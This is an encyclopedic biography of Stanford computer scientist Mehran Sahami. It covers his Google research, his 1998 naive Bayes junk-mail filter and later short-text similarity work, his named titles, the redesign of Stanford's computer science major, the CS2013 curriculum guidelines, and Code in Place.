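# Mehran Sahami: from machine learning research at Google to teaching and leading computer science at Stanford

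## Career, posts and honors

Mehran Sahami (born 1970) is an Iranian-American computer scientist who has chaired Stanford University's computer science department since 2023. He trained in machine learning, in which programs learn rules from example data, and in 1998 he co-wrote an early paper on filters that learn to spot junk e-mail. He then worked in industry, including five years as a research scientist at Google. In 2007 he returned to Stanford in a mainly teaching role, and most of his work since has been in computing education. He led a redesign of Stanford's computer science major and co-chaired the group that produced the 2013 international guidelines for computer science degrees. He teaches the university's introductory programming course and a course on ethics and technology policy.

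### Student, engineer, lecturer

In an interview with Kang (2015), *Where Computer Science and Education Intersect*, Sahami traced his start to fifth grade, when his elementary school got a few PET computers with 4K of memory each and taught some pupils basic programming. In junior high he taught himself more on an Apple IIe at home, mostly by making games. He said he did nothing serious with programming until he reached Stanford and took CS 106A, Programming Methodology, the introductory course he now teaches.

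Sahami earned all three of his degrees at Stanford. Brown (2011), *University names six new Bass Fellows*, dates the bachelor's to 1992, the master's to 1993 and the doctorate to 1999. His doctoral adviser was Daphne Koller, a specialist in probabilistic machine learning, and his thesis was titled *Using Machine Learning to Improve Information Access*. His official Stanford University profile, *Mehran Sahami*, lists a conference paper from 1993 and well over a dozen more papers and reports from before he finished the doctorate.

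From there he went to Epiphany, a Californian maker of customer management software, where he worked for several years as a senior engineering manager. Sahami's own page, *Mehran Sahami*, gives that title, and Kang also describes him as an engineering manager there. Some online biographies mistakenly call him a senior research scientist at Epiphany. An older copy of Wikipedia's *Mehran Sahami* lists him as a senior research scientist at Google and a senior engineering manager at Epiphany, and someone later seems to have combined the Google title with the Epiphany name.

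Sahami joined Google in 2002 as a full-time senior research scientist, left in 2007, and consulted for the company part-time until 2010. According to his publisher's author blurb on Audiobooks.com's *Mehran Sahami*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin recruited him "in its start-up days". The Computer History Museum's *Mehran Sahami* similarly places him at Google "in the early days of the startup". Google was four years old in 2002 and still two years away from selling shares to the public, so it was young, but Sahami was not there at the founding. Brin may well have recruited him, since the two were doctoral students in the same Stanford department in the 1990s, but the claim rests on the blurb, and Sahami does not mention it in his own short account.

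At Google, Sahami worked on problems larger than any a university could offer. "You don't get billions of web queries at Stanford," he told Kang, adding that he got a sense of how to approach problems with that much data and computing power. His papers from those years deal mostly with web search and measuring similarity. Aspen Ideas' *Mehran Sahami*, a speaker biography, credits him with more than 20 patents on web search, recommendations in social networks and spam filtering.

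He also taught throughout this period. As an undergraduate he had been a section leader, a student who teaches a small group within a large course, and as a graduate student he had taught some classes of his own. From 2001 to 2006 he was a part-time lecturer in Stanford's computer science department, and for about four of those years he also worked full-time at Google.

### The return to Stanford

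Sahami joined the Stanford faculty in 2007. Eight years later he told Kang that he had always been interested in teaching, and that the chance to return full time let him "make teaching and education my primary focus". He did not say whether anything about Google made him want to leave. But he had lectured on the side for years while working full time elsewhere, so he probably does like teaching, and there is no competing account of the move.

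His publications change subject at about the same time. Up to 2008 they are mostly about text, search and clustering, ending with a paper on search for Google TV. From 2010 nearly every title is about education, including curricula, a probability course for computer scientists, how students learn to program, and why they drop out of the major. He told Kang that he still used machine learning, but now mostly to analyze educational data. His example was a system that gives beginners hints as they write programs, which Chris Piech, then his graduate student, had built.

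He took on an administrative job at once. Stanford's official profile lists him as associate chair for education from 2007 to 2022, the period in which he led the redesign of the major, and as chair of the department from 2023. Several biographies still give the older title. *Mehran Sahami*, a page on the site of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists him as chair in the heading but as associate chair in the paragraph below. The Computer History Museum also lists him as associate chair. The dates in the official profile show that he no longer holds that post.

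He appears to still be chair. Stanford's profile listed him as the current chair in September 2026, and there has been no public sign of a successor since. He has continued to teach as chair. In 2025–26 he taught the ethics course in the winter and CS 106A in the spring.

### What a Professor (Teaching) is

Sahami's rank is Professor (Teaching). Under *Chapter 2* of Stanford University's faculty handbook, which covers appointments, this rank belongs to a non-tenure line, separate from the "tenure line" of the more familiar kind of professor. Tenure is security of appointment until retirement. A Professor (Teaching) is first appointed for up to six years, and Stanford can then renew the appointment for a "continuing term", which never requires reappointment. In everyday life this must feel much like tenure, but it is formally weaker. Stanford can end a continuing term for just cause, but also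 because the professor's work is no longer satisfactory, or because the department's needs or funds have changed. In those last cases the professor gets fourteen months' notice.

Stanford University's promotion form, *B3 Stanford Professoriate* (2014), dates from roughly the time when Sahami rose from associate to full professor, so it is a reasonable guide to how his colleagues would have judged him. To give someone tenure, a department has to show "true distinction in scholarship". The candidate must be among the best of their generation in a broadly defined field and likely to become one of the very best in it. The department normally collects eight to twelve letters from referees, who compare the candidate with four to six other scholars.

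A Professor (Teaching) must meet a higher standard for teaching and a different one for scholarship. Four to six referees usually write letters, mainly about the candidate's contribution to teaching. They may come from inside Stanford and need not compare the candidate with anyone. Undergraduates also write letters. If the candidate is also an active scholar, at least three referees assess that work, and the department expects a strong contributor "though not necessarily a leader in the field".

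Stanford also has the post of Professor (Research), which is nearly the reverse of Sahami's. Its holders meet the tenure line's standard for research but not for teaching, and their appointments normally last only as long as research grants pay their salaries. Sahami's post does not depend on grants in this way, and he has run the department despite being outside the tenure line.

Stanford lets people omit "(Teaching)" from the title in everyday use. This explains why Brown describes him in 2011 as an "associate professor of computer science" and many later biographies call him a professor. The shorter titles don't mean that he ever moved between the two faculty lines.

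### The named titles

Sahami lists five titles under his name on his page. Apart from his rank, they are easy to confuse, partly because universities use "chair" for both the head of a department and a professorship funded by a gift.

Sahami is the James and Ellenor Chesebrough Professor in the School of Engineering. This is an endowed professorship, which is funded by a gift and named after the donor or someone the donor chose. It is an honor and carries no administrative duties. At Stanford, donors can choose the school, department or general field, but not the professor. The dean recommends a professor to the provost, the university's chief academic officer, who makes the decision and can withdraw the title. Nominees are normally full professors with tenure or a continuing term, so Sahami presumably has a continuing term.

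Sahami's Chesebrough appointment probably dates from between 2019 and 2022. A Stanford Law School biography doesn't mention it, and that biography must date from 2019 or later because it calls Jerry Brown the "former" governor of California. Biographies at the Computer History Museum and Stanford HAI list the Chesebrough title alongside the post of associate chair, which Sahami gave up in 2022. These dates are inferred from outdated web pages, and the 2019 limit is less certain than the 2022 one because a biography can omit a title.

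Sahami is Tencent Chair of the Computer Science Department, an administrative post named for its donor, a Chinese internet company. The title does not make him a Tencent employee. Stanford University's *Endowed Positions at Stanford* lists similar posts in the same school, such as the Shriram Chair of the Department of Bioengineering and the Frederick Emmons Terman Dean of the School of Engineering. Stanford's rules allow it to tie an endowed title to a particular office. If the Tencent title works this way, Sahami has held it since he became chair in 2023, and it will pass to his successor when he steps down.

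Stanford first named Sahami a Bass University Fellow in Undergraduate Education, an award for teaching undergraduates, in October 2011, when it chose six fellows. He received the Robert and Ruth Halperin University Fellowship, and the provost later reappointed him to it (*Stanford provost announces Bass University Fellows in Undergraduate Education*). The announcement is undated, but the reappointment was probably in 2016, the year that the university's list of *Bass University Fellows* gives for three professors who received their first fellowships in the same round. Anne and Robert Bass provided matching funds to start the program in 2001, and each fellowship is named after another donor to undergraduate education. Fellows serve for five years and can join a council that advises the vice provost for undergraduate education (Weiner, 2026, *Stanford recognizes 2026 Bass University Fellows*).

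Sahami now uses the title Bass University Fellow in Undergraduate Education, which professors hold for life after giving up one of the program's named fellowships. Many biographies still call him the Halperin Fellow, a fellowship that went to the sociologist Tomás Jiménez in 2021, according to Stanford University's *Stanford faculty members named as 2021 Bass University Fellows in Undergraduate Education* (2021). Weiner reports that Jiménez received a second term in October 2026. Piech, Sahami's former graduate student and now an associate professor, joined the program in the 2026 round.

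Sahami's remaining title is Senior Fellow, by courtesy, at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. At Stanford, a courtesy appointment recognizes a professor's contributions to another part of the university. It usually includes no money or space, and it never includes a vote in that part of the university.

### Honors and public service

The graduating class of 2013 chose Sahami to give the Class Day Lecture, a talk for seniors and their families on commencement weekend. He urged them to use their "superpower" to improve the world. In 2014 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society of computer scientists, gave him its Presidential Award for leading the three-year effort to write Computer Science Curricula 2013. ACM issued these guidelines for undergraduate degrees with the IEEE Computer Society. In 2019 ACM made him a Distinguished Member, a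 grade it awards for educational, engineering and scientific contributions to computing.

Sahami was elected to the ACM Council and helped lead ACM's Education Board from 2014 to 2018. Some biographies call him the board's chair, but the dated entry in his Stanford profile says "co-chair", which is probably more accurate. He also co-founded two research meetings, the Symposium on Educational Advances in Artificial Intelligence, first held in 2010, and the ACM Conference on Learning at Scale.

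Sahami's service outside universities has focused on schools. Since 2013 he has sat on the advisory board of Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science for schoolchildren. In 2018 Governor Jerry Brown appointed him to the panel that advised California on its plan for teaching the subject from kindergarten to twelfth grade. This work may stem from a concern he described in the interview with Kang, that students reach college after years of mathematics, science and writing but often with no computing, because mainly well-resourced high schools offer it. He thought earlier exposure would do the most to bring in students from groups the field had missed.

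Sahami writes that he serves on advisory boards of various companies to keep "a foot in the start-up world". According to the Computer History Museum, he is also a limited partner in several venture capital funds, which means he invests in them but doesn't manage them. These business ties are relevant background to *System Error*, a book he co-wrote that criticizes the big technology companies.

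## Machine learning research: the junk-mail filter and web search

Sahami's best-known early paper on text is *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), written with Dumais and colleagues. It proposed a filter that learns from a user's own mail and estimates the probability that a message is junk. Users of existing filters generally had to write the rules themselves, for example to discard any message containing "free money". Such rules become less effective as senders change their wording, and they classify a message as junk or not without indicating how certain the answer is.

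Sahami was then at Stanford, and his co-authors, Susan Dumais, David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, were at Microsoft Research. The filter built on work he had done with Koller, his adviser. In 1996 the two had published a method for choosing which features a classifier should keep, and in 1997 they published a method for sorting documents into a hierarchy of topics based on very few of their words.

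### How the filter works

The filter learns from messages that a person has labeled as junk or legitimate. It turns each message into a list of features, each either present or absent. Most features are words, and a word that appears ten times counts the same as one that appears once.

Sahami and his co-authors also added features by hand. About 35 were phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21". About 20 more were based on something other than wording. Junk almost never came from .edu addresses, for example, and rarely had attachments. It mostly arrived at night, and its subject lines were often full of dollar signs and other symbols. The team came up with most of these 20 in one short brainstorming meeting.

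This gives thousands of possible features, too many to estimate well from a small collection of mail. The filter drops words that appear fewer than three times and then scores each remaining feature X by its mutual information with the class C (junk or legitimate):

MI(X; C) = Σ P(X, C) · log [ P(X, C) / (P(X) · P(C)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of present or absent and junk or legitimate. If a word is equally common in both kinds of mail, P(X, C) equals P(X) · P(C), every logarithm is zero, and so is the word's score. The filter keeps the 500 features with the highest scores. Sahami and his co-authors chose 500 because it worked reliably in early trials, but they did not test carefully for the best number.

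For a new message with the feature list x, Bayes' rule gives the probability of junk:

P(junk | x) = P(x | junk) · P(junk) / P(x)

The difficult part is estimating P(x | junk), the probability that a junk message would have exactly this list. With 500 features, almost every message has a combination that is absent from the filter's training messages. A naive Bayes classifier avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent within each class. It can then multiply 500 simple numbers, such as the share of junk messages that contain "money".

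The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The filter starts with the prior odds, the ratio of junk to legitimate mail in general. For each feature, it then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that feature is in junk than in legitimate mail.

### Why the threshold is 99.9%

The filter blocks a message only if the probability of junk is above 99.9%, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing one more advertisement. In 2000 Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, worked out how much worse this threshold implies. Suppose that losing a legitimate message costs λ times as much as letting a junk message through, and that a message is junk with probability p. Blocking it has an expected cost of λ(1 − p), and delivering it has an expected cost of p. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

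p > λ(1 − p), or equivalently p > λ / (1 + λ)

Setting λ / (1 + λ) to 0.999 gives λ = 999, so losing one good message counts as much as letting 999 junk messages through.

In an example with invented numbers, one message in five is junk, so the prior odds of junk are 1 to 4. A message contains a phrase that is 20 times more common in junk than in legitimate mail, and has a type of subject line that is 25 times more common in junk. Its other features are equally common in both. The odds that it is junk are ¼ × 20 × 25 = 125 to 1, a probability of 99.2%, and the filter delivers it. If the message also has a third feature that is 10 times more common in junk, the odds rise to 1,250 to 1, a probability of 99.92%, and the filter blocks it.

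The independence assumption can cause errors here. Suppose the third feature almost always appears together with the second, as "free money" does with "free". It then adds hardly any new evidence, and the true odds are still about 125 to 1. But the filter multiplies by 10 anyway and blocks a message it should have delivered. Sahami and his co-authors knew about this problem and doubted that the probabilities were very accurate, but after examining the values closely they judged that 99.9% was still a reasonable cutoff.

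### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 1,789 real messages, of which 1,578 were junk. Sahami and his co-authors trained the filter on the oldest 1,538 messages and tested it on the 251 that arrived later. They measured precision, the share of flagged messages that were junk, and recall, the share of junk messages that the filter flagged. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's percentages, which are consistent with a test set of 175 junk and 76 legitimate messages.

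| Features | Junk precision | Junk recall | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 97.1% | 94.3% | 5 of 76 |
| Words and phrases | 97.6% | 94.3% | 4 of 76 |
| Words, phrases and other hand-made features | 100% | 98.3% | 0 of 76 |

The phrases barely helped, but the features from the brainstorming meeting helped a lot. However, the test used few messages. The rise in recall from 94.3% to 98.3% comes from catching seven more junk messages, and a filter that blocks nearly 4% of legitimate mail could, by luck, block none of 76 legitimate messages.

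Sahami and his colleagues then tried to improve the filter by splitting junk into two kinds, pornographic and other, because their language is quite different. They used 1,183 messages, 267 of them for testing, and counted a junk message as caught whichever kind the filter assigned it to. Even with this lenient scoring, junk recall fell from 94.2% to 77.0%, and precision fell from 98.9% to 95.5%. They thought the main reason was that the filter had more quantities to estimate and less data for each one. Also, a word that separates junk from legitimate mail well may not help tell one kind of junk from the other.

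Both of these collections came from saved mail folders, and the users had deleted many legitimate messages that they had read once and didn't need. So Sahami and his co-authors also ran a more realistic trial. They trained the filter on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year and tested it on all 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories about hype in the search engine industry. The researchers reasoned that the user would have lost nothing important and concluded that the filter was practical for commercial use.

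This conclusion doesn't fit well with the 99.9% threshold, which treats a lost message as 999 times worse than a junk message. On that scale, the 45 junk messages would have done 45 units of harm without a filter. With the filter, the harm was 9 for the missed junk plus 3 × 999 for the lost messages, or 3,006, so the user would have been far better off without it. The filter comes out ahead only if a lost message is less than 12 times as bad as a junk message. One fair reply is that these three messages were worth very little, but nobody can know that in advance about the next three, and one week of one person's mail is limited evidence.

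Androutsopoulos and colleagues ran into the same problem with more data. They mixed 481 junk messages with 2,412 from a mailing list for linguists, then trained the filter on nine tenths of the collection and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times so that every message was tested. Precision and recall were again high. But when they counted losing a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as letting a junk message through, the filter was better than no filter only with exactly 300 features and all the available training data. When they counted it as 9 times as bad, or equally bad, the filter was consistently useful. They used words alone, so they did not test the hand-made features that had helped most in 1998. Still, their conclusion that a filter like this is not safe if it deletes what it blocks seems right, and the one-week trial supports it.

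The obvious remedy is to keep the mail instead of deleting it. The patent on the filter, *Technique which utilizes a probabilistic classifier to detect "junk" e-mail*, by Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, describes a separate spam folder with the least certain messages at the top, so the user can check those few before emptying it. When the user moves a message between folders, the program can learn from the correction. The patent's preferred classifier is also a different one, a modified support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. The 1998 paper had already suggested this as a next step.

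### Who invented the spam filter

Sahami was not the inventor of spam filtering. Filters with hand-written rules were on sale before his paper came out, and he was one of its four authors, three of them at Microsoft. Microsoft also owns the patent. In its international version, Horvitz and colleagues date the original US application to 23 June 1998 and list five inventors, the four authors and John Platt. They received the US patent in December 2000. Google had no part in this work, since Sahami joined it only in 2002.

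He was not the first to sort mail with naive Bayes either. Jason Rennie's program ifile, whose copyright notice starts in 1996, learns which folder a user would put each message in. Rennie's manual for the program, *IFILE(1)*, names naive Bayes as its method, and an example in his *I file with ifile* includes a spam folder. But ifile is a general mail sorter. It has no special features for junk, and it does not treat losing a legitimate message as worse than missing a piece of spam.

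Sahami and his co-authors have a stronger claim to one of the first papers on Bayesian filtering of junk mail in particular. Androutsopoulos and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to use machine learning against spam, but they had missed a similar filter that Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented at the same 1998 workshop. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, names the two workshop papers as apparently the first.

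Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, did the most to make the method popular, with his August 2002 essay "A Plan for Spam". He learned of the two earlier papers from readers after he wrote it. He decided that Bayesian filters weren't already in wide use because the early ones hadn't been good enough. Pantel and Lin's filter caught 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham's caught 99.5% and, at that point, had not blocked a single legitimate message out of about 4,000. The filter in the 1998 one-week trial did worse than either, catching 80% of junk and blocking 1.7% of legitimate mail.

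Graham attributed the difference partly to having much more training data and partly to using the message headers, which Pantel and Lin had ignored. His numbers come from his own inbox, and he warned that his rate of wrongly blocked mail was not reliable. He also argued that filters should use the structure of e-mail and treat blocking a legitimate message as a different kind of error from letting spam through, both of which Sahami and his co-authors had done in 1998.

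Spam filters still learn from examples, but with much larger models. By the 2024 holiday season, Gmail was using a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, the model blocked 20% more spam than before.

### Comparing short texts with search results

At Google, Sahami worked on how to tell whether two short phrases mean similar things, which a search engine often has to do, for example to suggest related searches. The usual method turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per word, and takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. This works for long documents, which share many words if they are about the same subject. But "AI" and "artificial intelligence" have no words in common, so their cosine is 0. "Graphical models" and "graphical interface" score 0.5 because they share a word, although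 they are about different things.

Sahami and Heilman, in *A Web-based Kernel Function for Measuring the Similarity of Short Text Snippets*, published in 2006, got around this by comparing what the web has to say about each phrase. Timothy Heilman was also at Google. Their method has these steps:

1. Run the short text x as a web search and take the top n results.
2. Turn each result into a vector of words. The weight of a word is tf × log(N / df), where tf is how often it appears in that result, N is the number of documents in a large sample of the web, and df is how many of those contain the word. Words that are frequent in the result but rare on the web get the most weight.
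3. Keep the 50 words with the highest weights and scale the vector to length 1.
4. Average the n vectors and scale the average to length 1. This is the "query expansion" of x, or QE(x).

The similarity of two texts is then the inner product of their expansions, which means multiplying the two weights for each word and adding up the results:

K(x, y) = QE(x) · QE(y)

The score runs from 0, when the expansions have no words in common, to 1, when they are identical. "AI" scores 0.831 with "artificial intelligence" but only 0.391 with "artificial insemination", because web pages use the abbreviation much more often in the first sense. The method can also connect some questions with their answers. "Who shot Abraham Lincoln" scores 0.730 with "John Wilkes Booth" and 0.597 with "Abraham Lincoln". The scores depend on what was on the web at the time. "Microsoft CEO" scored 0.838 with Steve Ballmer,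 who had the job then, and 0.317 with Bill Gates, who had held it before.

A simpler way to use search results was to count how many of the top 200 pages two searches have in common. Sahami and Heilman showed why this fails on the web. Suppose two searches are so similar that the same T pages are equally relevant to both, and the search engine in effect picks n of them at random each time. The expected overlap is then n / T. With 200 results and a million relevant pages, that is 0.0002, even though the searches mean the same thing. Sahami and Heilman's measure avoids this problem because it compares the average content of the results, and an average over 200 pages is about equally accurate whether the engine draws them from ten thousand pages or ten million.

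They tested the measure by building a system that suggested related searches from a stock of about 116 million popular queries. Nine computer scientists rated 379 suggestions for 118 queries on a scale from 1 (off topic) to 5 (fantastic), where 3 meant about as good as the original query. Ratings averaged close to 3 and tended to rise with the similarity score. The system could offer two suggestions per query that were, on average, slightly better than what the user had typed. It also made mistakes, such as suggesting "new valentine one", which refers to a radar detector, for "valentines day" with a fairly high similarity score of 0.671.

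Sahami and Heilman deliberately did not compare their system with others, so their test shows that the measure is useful but not that it beats the alternatives. The following year, Yih and Meek (2007) built on the measure and outperformed it in *Improving Similarity Measures for Short Segments of Text*. They still expanded each text with search results but replaced the tf × log(N / df) weights with weights based on how relevant each word is to the text. They improved accuracy further by using machine learning to help judge similarity, and their methods beat the other leading ones at suggesting queries.

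### Recommending communities on Orkut

Sahami had already compared similarity measures in a setting where he could see how people used the results. Members of Orkut, a Google social network named after its creator, Orkut Buyukkokten, could join communities devoted to shared interests. In *Evaluating similarity measures*, Spertus, Sahami and Buyukkokten (2005) tested six ways to choose which communities to recommend. Ellen Spertus had earlier written a program to detect hostile messages, which Sahami and his co-authors discussed in the 1998 filter paper.

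The problem is collaborative filtering, which means making recommendations to people based on what many other users have done. There are many reasonable ways to do this, and they can give different answers. For example, a program that only counts shared members will tend to recommend the biggest communities to everyone, while one that corrects too strongly for size may recommend tiny communities based on two or three people. Researchers had proposed many such measures and tested them one at a time, but had not compared them with each other on a large live service.

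Spertus and colleagues judged the six measures by how often members visited the communities each one recommended and how often they then joined. This is better evidence than the ratings in the query study, which came from nine specialists who knew they were taking part in a test. Joining is also a more convincing sign of interest than visiting, since people click out of curiosity. People may choose a recommendation because it is near the top of the list rather than because it suits them, so the researchers also examined how the order of the recommendations affected members' choices.

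## Redesigning the computer science major and teaching it at scale

When Sahami became associate chair for education in 2007, Stanford's computer science major was short of students. Enrollment had soared during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then collapsed because students feared the jobs had gone. The department needed to show that the subject "isn't just sitting in a cube all day", Sahami said in Stanford Engineering's *Period of transition*. He led the faculty committee that redesigned the degree, and Stanford introduced the new version in 2008.

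### A small core and a choice of tracks

Sahami also thought the old degree was too rigid. He told Kang that "most students were taking the same fifteen classes", with a choice of two or three at the end, although computing had by then developed many specialties. The official requirements, listed in Stanford University's *Computer Science 2007-2008 Program Sheet*, were a little more flexible than that. Beyond mathematics, science and the introductory courses, students took twelve or thirteen courses. Seven were mostly fixed: two in programming, two in theory, and one each in digital hardware, artificial intelligence and project work. Students chose the other five or six from lists, so someone set on artificial intelligence could already take four or five courses on it.

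The new degree cut the common part to six core courses, three on theory and three on programming and systems:

- CS 103, Mathematical Foundations of Computing
- CS 109, Introduction to Probability for Computer Scientists
- CS 161, Design and Analysis of Algorithms
- CS 106B, Programming Abstractions
- CS 107, Computer Organization and Systems
- CS 110, Principles of Computer Systems

Each student then takes four or five courses in one track and two or three electives, at least seven in all. By 2013 the tracks were artificial intelligence, theory, systems, computer engineering, human-computer interaction, graphics, information, biocomputation, and an unspecialized one for students who wanted breadth. To make room, the department stopped requiring everyone to take separate courses in automata theory, object-oriented design, digital hardware and artificial intelligence. The faculty voted for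 the plan unanimously.

ACM and IEEE Computer Society's *Computer Science Curricula 2013* (2013), the guidelines whose development Sahami co-chaired, includes a sample student on the systems track. The student has never programmed, so they start with CS 106A, which leads to CS 103 and CS 106B. CS 106B leads to CS 107 and then CS 110. Probability requires both CS 103 and CS 106B, and algorithms comes after probability. The track courses are operating systems, networking, databases and digital hardware, and the electives are object-oriented design, human-computer interaction and security. A team software project and a course on computers, ethics and public policy bring the total to sixteen courses, not counting a year of calculus and a year of science.

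Students on the artificial intelligence track shared CS 106A and the core with students on other tracks, but little else. Stanford's 2008–09 requirements for the track were an introduction to artificial intelligence, two courses from a list of eight, and a fourth course that could come from linguistics or statistics. Students also took three electives, which could include psychology, philosophy or economics. If they chose artificial intelligence courses throughout, they could take seven, two or three more than the old degree allowed. Sahami told Kang that students could now become experts in an area without going to graduate school, and could spend their time on the part of the subject they liked most.

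### How much the redesign explains

Sahami, Aiken and Zelenski (2010), in *Expanding the frontiers of computer science*, reported that declarations of the major had risen by more than 40% since the new program began the year before. They also saw promising signs in feedback from students and comments from companies and other universities. But a one-year rise with no comparison group is weak evidence that the new program caused the increase, and the three were evaluating a program they had helped to design.

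Enrollment rose 83% in the first two years, according to Stanford Engineering, and Sahami put the rise from 2008 to 2016 at about 350% in The Stanford Daily's *16% of seniors are CS majors. How did we get here?* (2023). Part of this growth was recovery from the slump. More than 220 students declared the major in 2011–12, a record, but only 25% above the previous record from 2000–01.

Computer science was also booming elsewhere. According to The Stanford Daily's *CS in Crisis* (2019), degrees in the subject at universities that grant doctorates rose by almost 300% between 2009 and 2015. That is about a fourfold increase, and Stanford's 350% rise in enrollment is a 4.5-fold increase, only about an eighth larger. The comparison is rough because it sets students against degrees over slightly different years. Some of the other universities had also changed their degrees. Purdue University's *New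 Computer Science Curriculum* lists MIT, Berkeley and Stanford as having similar, recently revised programs. Still, most of Stanford's growth would probably have happened under the old degree. The redesign more likely explains Stanford's early growth, which was well ahead of the national trend.

The national boom less easily explains the rise in the share of women. In an interview for Stanford's program *The Future of Everything*, Sahami said that women made up more than a third of the majors, more than double their share ten years earlier. In 2015, computer science became the most popular major among women at Stanford, with about 214 women, or 30% of the total (The Star, *Computer science now top major for women at Stanford University*, 2015). By 2019 the share was almost 35%, while women received 18% of computer science bachelor's degrees nationally. The major had grown about fivefold in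 ten years, so the number of women must have risen roughly tenfold.

Sahami told The Stanford Daily that there was "a pretty strong correlation" between the new curriculum and these changes. But the department was also doing other things to attract students. Eric Roberts, who joined in 1990 to lead undergraduate teaching, had built introductory courses meant to draw students in, while many universities used theirs to weed students out. In the radio interview, Sahami also credited a less sexist culture, student groups, and examples that showed what computing can do for society.

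At Columbia, the share of women rose even faster, from 8% in 2008 to 37% in 2016 and 45% the following year, according to Columbia University (2016). Stanford's rise was therefore unusual but not unique, and the figures don't show how much of it was due to the tracks. Stanford made less progress on race. In 2020, only around 15% of its computer science students identified as Black or Latinx.

### The 2013 guidelines

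Sahami's work on the Stanford degree led to a role in updating the guidelines for computer science degrees that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society have issued roughly every ten years since 1968. In 2010 the two organizations appointed a steering committee for a new edition. Sahami chaired ACM's delegation, and Steve Roach, who worked at the engineering company Exelis, chaired the IEEE Computer Society's.

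Their main difficulty was that the field had grown and the length of a degree had not. The committee surveyed about 3,500 department chairs and directors of study. Only 201 replied, but they strongly wanted more on security and on parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. Earlier guidelines had a single core that every program was supposed to teach in full, yet many strong programs missed at least an hour of it. The committee therefore divided the material into three levels:

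- **Core Tier 1:** every program should teach all of this to every student.
- **Core Tier 2:** a program should aim to cover 90–100% of this, and at least 80%.
- **Elective:** students should study several of these areas in depth, because the core alone is not enough for a degree.

A program that covers 90% of Tier 2 needs as many core lecture hours as the 2008 guidelines required, so the new topics did not have to lengthen the degree. The committee sorted the topics into 18 knowledge areas but left universities to arrange them into courses. It offered the result as guidance and said nobody should use it as a minimum standard.

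A subcommittee with outside experts drafted each knowledge area. The committee then presented drafts at conferences, sent them to reviewers and collected comments online. In an announcement, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, invited comments on an early version called the "Strawman" draft. More than 100 people outside the steering committee contributed.

Stanford was one of four institutions that compared their whole curriculum with the guidelines. Its sample student specializing in systems covered 98% of Tier 1 and 79% of Tier 2, so the program in Sahami's own department fell just short on both. Because the core was small, the courses required of every computer science major covered only 80% of Tier 1 and 50% of Tier 2, and the rest depended on each student's choices. The sample student's coverage of security came entirely from one elective, so a student who chose differently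 could miss most of a subject that the surveyed departments had specifically asked for. A typical student at Williams College, a small liberal arts college, covered only 83% of Tier 1 and 60% of Tier 2.

The next edition, CS2023, kept the knowledge areas and the small compulsory core but replaced the two tiers with a "CS core" for every student and a "KA core" of topics that belong in any serious study of a particular knowledge area. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence joined the two older societies in producing it.

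### Open enrollment in CS 106A

By 2015 Sahami thought class size was probably the biggest problem his department faced. He told Kang that he would love to teach CS 106A as a ten-person seminar, but that 700 students every quarter would then lose access to it. Students who ask for smaller classes tend to assume they would get a place. The department tries not to cap its courses, so each student gets less attention. Sahami added that students who can't get help may become frustrated and look for solutions in places the course doesn't allow.

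Other universities limited entry to computer science. In 2019 Berkeley required a 3.3 grade average to enter its computer science major, and Carnegie Mellon admitted students to a separate school. At Stanford, the professor Philip Levis argued that every method he had seen for limiting enrollment would harm diversity. The faculty had voted unanimously against a quota some years earlier.

But staying open put a heavy strain on Stanford's computer science department. By 2019 it had 4% of the university's faculty and staff but about 20% of its undergraduate majors. A machine learning course began one term with 1,040 students, and one senior told the Daily that he didn't know his adviser's name. A committee of outside experts called the growth "unsustainable". Roberts said he retired from Stanford because of overload.

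Monica Lam, a professor at Stanford since 1988, thought that the department needed to hire many more faculty, and that students who had only known large classes couldn't tell what they were missing. This is a good objection to Sahami's argument, because he took the number of teachers as given. But hiring was hard, since few computer science students go on to a doctorate and nearby companies paid two or three times a university salary. Levis also doubted that the faculty should grow in step with enrollment, and thought the needs of the field should guide hiring.

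The department relied heavily on paid undergraduate section leaders in CS 106A and CS 106B. This system works at almost any size, because a larger class produces more students who can lead sections later. Section leaders give beginners someone to talk to, although they can't replace contact with researchers in the field.

Sahami and Piech also looked for ways to use data from students' programs. As a student works on a programming problem, a computer can save each version of the program. Piech grouped similar sequences of versions and analyzed them to find where students got stuck. He built his automatic hint system with data on more than a million students from Code.org's "Hour of Code" exercises. Sahami described a related idea to Lee (2020), in *Emerging Frontiers in Virtual Learning with Code in Place*. A person comments on one student's program, and software passes the comment on to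 other students whose programs have the same problem.

### Code in Place

In spring 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Sahami and Piech extended the section-leader model beyond Stanford with Code in Place, a free five-week online Python programming course based on CS 106A. Sahami told Lee that Piech was the driving force behind the logistics. Sahami and Piech recruited volunteer teachers first, because the number of teachers would determine how many students they could accept. People started about 80,000 applications, and the course accepted 10,000 students with around 900 volunteers, or about eleven students per teacher.

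Sahami thought earlier online courses had relied too much on making material available. Students put the work off because they could always do it later. In Code in Place, everyone moved through the course together, and a teacher noticed who came to the weekly section. Some students' computers couldn't run the usual programming software, so the team built a version that worked in a web browser.

According to *Creators of Code in Place champion human connection in two new courses* (Burks, 2026), nearly 100,000 students and 10,000 instructors had taken part in Code in Place by September 2026. Piech told Burks that around 70% of students finish. This is very high for a free online course, but students have to apply, so they are probably more committed than people who can enroll with a click.

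### The chatbot experiment

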